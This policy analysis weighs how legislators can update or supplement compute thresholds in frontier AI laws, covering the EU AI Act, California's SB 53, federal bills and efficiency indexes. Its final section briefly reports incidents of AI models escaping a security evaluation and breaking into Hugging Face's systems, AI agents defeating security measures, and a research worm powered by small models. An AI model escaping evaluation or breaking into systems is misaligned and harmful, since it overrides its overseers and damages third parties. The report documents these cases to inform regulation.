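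## Updating a threshold and combining it with other tests

No unit of compute keeps both a rule's coverage and the capability of models at the threshold constant, so legislators who want the rule to last have to update the threshold over time or add a second test. Most of these changes make it harder for a developer to know in advance whether the law will cover its next model.

### Rules that move the threshold automatically

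The table compares four rules over three years, assuming that the largest training run grows fourfold and algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Each rule starts with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, when the largest run uses 10^27 FLOP.

| Rule | Threshold after three years | Effective compute at the threshold | Largest run relative to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 10^26 FLOP | × 27 | 640 times |
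| Halved every year | 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP | × 3.4 | 5,120 times |
| Divided by the true gain in efficiency | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | × 1 | 17,280 times |
| A tenth of the largest run | 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP | × 1,728 | 10 times |

**A fixed yearly reduction** offsets some of the effect of better methods. It preserves almost all of the certainty of a fixed number, because a developer can work out the threshold for any future year. But the legislature has to choose the rate before anyone knows how fast methods will improve, so a slow rate is the safest guess. Halving the threshold each year leaves a smaller error than a fixed number if efficiency grows more than about 1.4-fold a year, and even the low end of Epoch AI's 95% range is 1.5-fold. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, capability at the halved threshold still rises fivefold a year.

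Coverage widens quickly under this rule. A developer whose runs stay at 10^25 FLOP would cross the threshold in the fourth year. An expiry date would make the legislature review the schedule before the rule covered many small companies.

The number of new models above a fixed threshold rises every year. A threshold set relative to the largest training run limits that growth. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold at one-tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. Hooker recommended a threshold that adjusts as the models on the market change, with compute as only one of several measures of risk.

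Of the four rules, this one lets capability at the threshold rise fastest, because the threshold goes up while methods also improve. A model that was dangerous enough to examine one year could go unexamined the next, just because a competitor had trained a larger one.

A developer's duties would also depend on its competitors' secret compute totals. Suppose the largest known run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which puts the threshold at 5 × 10^25, and a company plans a run of 8 × 10^25. If a rival then discloses a run of 10^27, the threshold doubles to 10^26 and the company is exempt. A regulator could restore some certainty by collecting totals in confidence and setting the threshold once a year.

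Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes mandatory government testing before release for "frontier-defining" models, on the grounds that their capabilities may be new and their risks less well understood. A criterion that compares models with one another suits that purpose, since testers learn most from the first model with a new ability. It is less suitable for a rule about safeguards, because later models with the same ability can do as much harm as the first.

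The AI Futures Project suggests a relative rule that doesn't require measuring compute. Under this rule, companies could use a model for AI research only some months after it finished training, perhaps nine. At the growth rates in the table, a nine-month delay corresponds to a 6.4-fold difference in effective compute. If progress sped up, the same delay would put the models available for research further behind the companies' newest ones.

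### Amendment by officials

A review can correct a threshold that has drifted in either direction, but only after a delay. If efficiency triples every year and an amendment takes 18 months, capability at the threshold rises about fivefold in the meantime.

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold and more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, and the article leaves the Commission to decide which matters more.

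California's yearly review has less force because the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, and the legislature must pass a bill to adopt them. Most California bills take effect on 1 January of the following year, so a recommendation made at the first deadline, 1 January 2027, would normally change the threshold no earlier than January 2028. An earlier version of SB 53 would have allowed quicker updates. According to the California State Assembly (2025), it let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" through regulations.

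Governor Newsom has also looked for ways to save time. On 2 December, Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that Newsom planned an executive order to help agencies prepare for AI laws before the legislature passes them. The order could shorten the wait after a vote, but the legislature would still have to vote first.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and lists the choice of which companies to cover among the design decisions that will shape California's approach for years. If reports cover only models above 10^26 FLOP, anyone reviewing that threshold will have little evidence about whether models below it are dangerous.

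Congress is considering a more flexible version of the same threshold. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill counts a model as frontier above 10^26 operations but allows that threshold to be changed by rule. It also adds duties according to the developer's size. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, and the largest would also have to hire licensed outside organisations to assess them continuously.

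A federal definition could change California's without overriding it. SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, requires the state's reviewers to align with a definition in federal law as far as the purposes of the state law allow. A federal agency that raised its threshold to 10^27 would therefore put pressure on California to follow.

### The case for a moving definition

Michelle Lopes Maldonado goes further in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, August 2026). She wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write a definition of frontier AI based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly, in consultation with industry. She gives both kinds of drift as reasons. She cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and says the threshold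 was meant for a handful. She also points out that distillation, better training methods and long reasoning let equally capable models fall under different rules.

Maldonado is right that a fixed count produces both errors, but one moving definition may not fix both. She wants the definition to track capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk and to keep the category relatively small. If 200 models could each help someone make a biological weapon, the definition could keep the category small only by leaving out most of them. The EU's Act has the same problem, because it defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model can lose that status without becoming any safer.

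A capability definition also gives a developer less notice than a count of operations. If a federal agency wrote the definition, companies would at least have one authority to ask, but that would not help them predict what their next model will be able to do.

### An official index of effective compute

A public index of algorithmic efficiency could also be used to lower the threshold automatically, much as price indexes are used to raise pensions. The AI Futures Project makes a similar proposal, in which the government would measure frontier capabilities and adjust its rules accordingly. It might use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and add some private benchmarks so that companies could not easily train for the test.

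Statistical agencies have long experience of indexes that affect people's rights, and it suggests that this one would be hard to run.

An efficiency index would depend on data from perhaps five or ten developers. Its result would set those developers' duties, so each would have a reason to understate its progress. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, by contrast, collects prices from thousands of sellers, mostly on a voluntary basis, and promises to use their answers only for statistics. A US law, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, bars agencies from using data collected under such a promise to enforce rules against the company that supplied it.

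Publishing the index could also expose trade secrets. If it averaged the gains of two companies, each could work out the other's figure from its own. Statistical agencies normally withhold results in such cases. An agency could avoid asking companies for their figures by measuring open models against its own public training recipe, but it would miss the leading companies' secret methods, which matter most for a threshold.

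The US Bureau of Labor Statistics revises each producer price index four months after first publishing it, to include late survey responses. It treats its main consumer price index as final unless it finds an error, which makes that index easier to use in contracts. Federal income tax brackets follow a different consumer price index, which the bureau revises for about a year. Congress specified in the tax code which published values count, so later revisions don't change anyone's tax bill.

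A law could freeze an efficiency index in the same way, but the revisions would be far larger. Zhu revised an estimate of the yearly fall in AI prices from 0.73 to 0.51, in natural logs, between two versions of one study. Over three years, that difference would change a threshold by a factor of 1.9. A new reference method or a corrected training total could have a greater effect.

A revision that changes someone's duties is harder to apply retroactively than one that changes a payment. In 2000 the Bureau of Labor Statistics found an error in its consumer price index. The Social Security increase for December 1999 should have been 2.5% instead of 2.4%, and Congress ordered the government to pay pensioners the difference. But if a revised compute threshold newly covers a training run that has already finished, the developer can't go back and notify a regulator before the run.

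Suppose an agency sets the threshold at 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP in January, and a company trains a model with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in March. In July the agency revises its index and finds that the correct threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the revision applies retroactively, the company has broken a rule it could not have known about. If it applies only to later models, the company's model stays exempt even though it is as capable as models the law now covers. A fair compromise would be to impose no penalty for the past but require a risk assessment within a few months if the company still offers the model.

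A small revision also matters more for a threshold than for a tax, because moving a compute threshold by 2% can determine whether a developer near it has every duty in the law or none, while moving a tax bracket by 2% changes most people's bills only slightly. With efficiency estimates so far apart, an official index seems more useful as evidence for a yearly review than as a formula that changes the law by itself. The reviewers could then see the range of estimates and explain why they chose a number. GAO found that this explanation was missing when the government raised its limits on computer exports.

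### A second test alongside compute

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends combining training compute with other measures for most purposes. It also advises policymakers to be ready to replace a measure that no longer works, not just update its threshold value.

Adding a second test to a threshold can only narrow coverage if a model has to meet both, and can only widen it if either is enough. SB 1047 required both, so its cost test could only exempt models.

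In July 2025, a committee of the California State Assembly added a revenue test of $100 million to SB 53's definition of a large developer, to avoid overburdening start-ups. By September the figure had risen to $500 million. A revenue test gives companies certainty because they know last year's revenue before they start training.

Anthropic's proposal to cover models above 10^25 FLOP from large developers uses a similar pair of tests with a lower compute threshold. Unlike any single FLOP threshold, it can cover the efficient leading lab in the earlier example, which used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, without also covering the smaller firm that used 6 × 10^25 to train a weaker model. The next table adds invented revenues and a third developer, which spends $600 million a year on research but sells nothing.

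| Rule | Leading lab: 2 × 10^25 FLOP, revenue $5 billion | Smaller firm: 6 × 10^25 FLOP, revenue $50 million | Research lab: 3 × 10^25 FLOP, no revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 FLOP | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Above 10^25 FLOP, and revenue above $500 million | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Above 10^25 FLOP, and revenue or research spending above $500 million | Covered | Exempt | Covered |

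The third rule covers the leading lab but not the smaller firm, as its supporters intend. It also misses the research lab, which may have the more dangerous model. Adding research spending corrects this, though accountants would have to decide what counts as AI research at a company that also makes phones or cars.

The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, has a longer list of company-level tests: over $500 million a year in AI research spending, the same amount in revenue from AI products, $1 billion in capital raised for AI, more than 500 employees working on AI, and 10^26 operations "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation". A separate requirement concerns the capability of the company's systems. The capital test would cover a well-funded laboratory before its first sale. Headcount is the weakest test because AI agents now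 do a growing share of the work and a small team can direct many of them.

Tests based on company size still work fairly well as training methods improve, because a large developer stays large even if it needs fewer operations. However, they miss a small company that distils a dangerous model from someone else's. A fixed limit of $500 million will also cover more companies each year as the industry grows, which Sacks objects to.

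### Designation below the threshold

The EU uses its second test to widen coverage. Article 52 of the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the kinds of input and output the model handles, benchmark results and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

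The Commission can use this power to account for better methods, distillation and heavy inference, because it can examine what a finished model does. But developers have less certainty as a result. A company that trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP can check that it is below the threshold, but it can't rule out a later designation. As a partial remedy, the company can submit a reasoned request for reassessment six months after the decision, and the Act requires the Commission to consider it.

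The 10^25 FLOP threshold determines who has the burden of proof, because companies above it can rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The developer has to show that a model above the threshold should be exempt, and the Commission has to show that a model below it should be covered. This limits the harm from setting the threshold too high or too low, if the Commission has the staff to use its powers.

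### Incidents that the threshold did not catch

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a security evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

SB 53 treats a loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which a computer break-in usually doesn't. Because this test is based on harm, lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, or switching to effective compute, would have made no difference. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI did notify EU authorities, although the European rules don't require an independent investigation afterwards.

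Other incidents may involve models that no frontier law covers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) describe an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models, small enough to run locally, to power a computer worm that adapted as it spread between devices. Matias and Zhang call for independent incident reporting that covers open models and AI agents as well as frontier models.

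California has since moved in this direction. In September, Governor Newsom signed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cited both AI agents that had defeated companies' security measures and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products. The report that followed in November, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends wider incident reporting and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown. It also recommends that the state set baseline standards for "all AI companies", with independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

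If the legislature took "all" literally, 10^26 would no longer determine who has to meet the baseline. No capable model could escape the baseline by using fewer operations, but a company that adapts a small model to book dental appointments would also need independent tests. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay in Transformer written after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, defends compute thresholds as the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation. Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit, who have both worked at OpenAI, returned to the dispute in June 2026, with Achiam opposing FLOP limits and Shavit supporting them.

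Some duties burden developers much more than others. Reporting serious incidents costs a company almost nothing until one happens, so a legislature can apply that duty to small developers at little cost. Independent testing costs money for every model, including the harmless ones, and a legislature that requires it still needs a way to decide which models to test.
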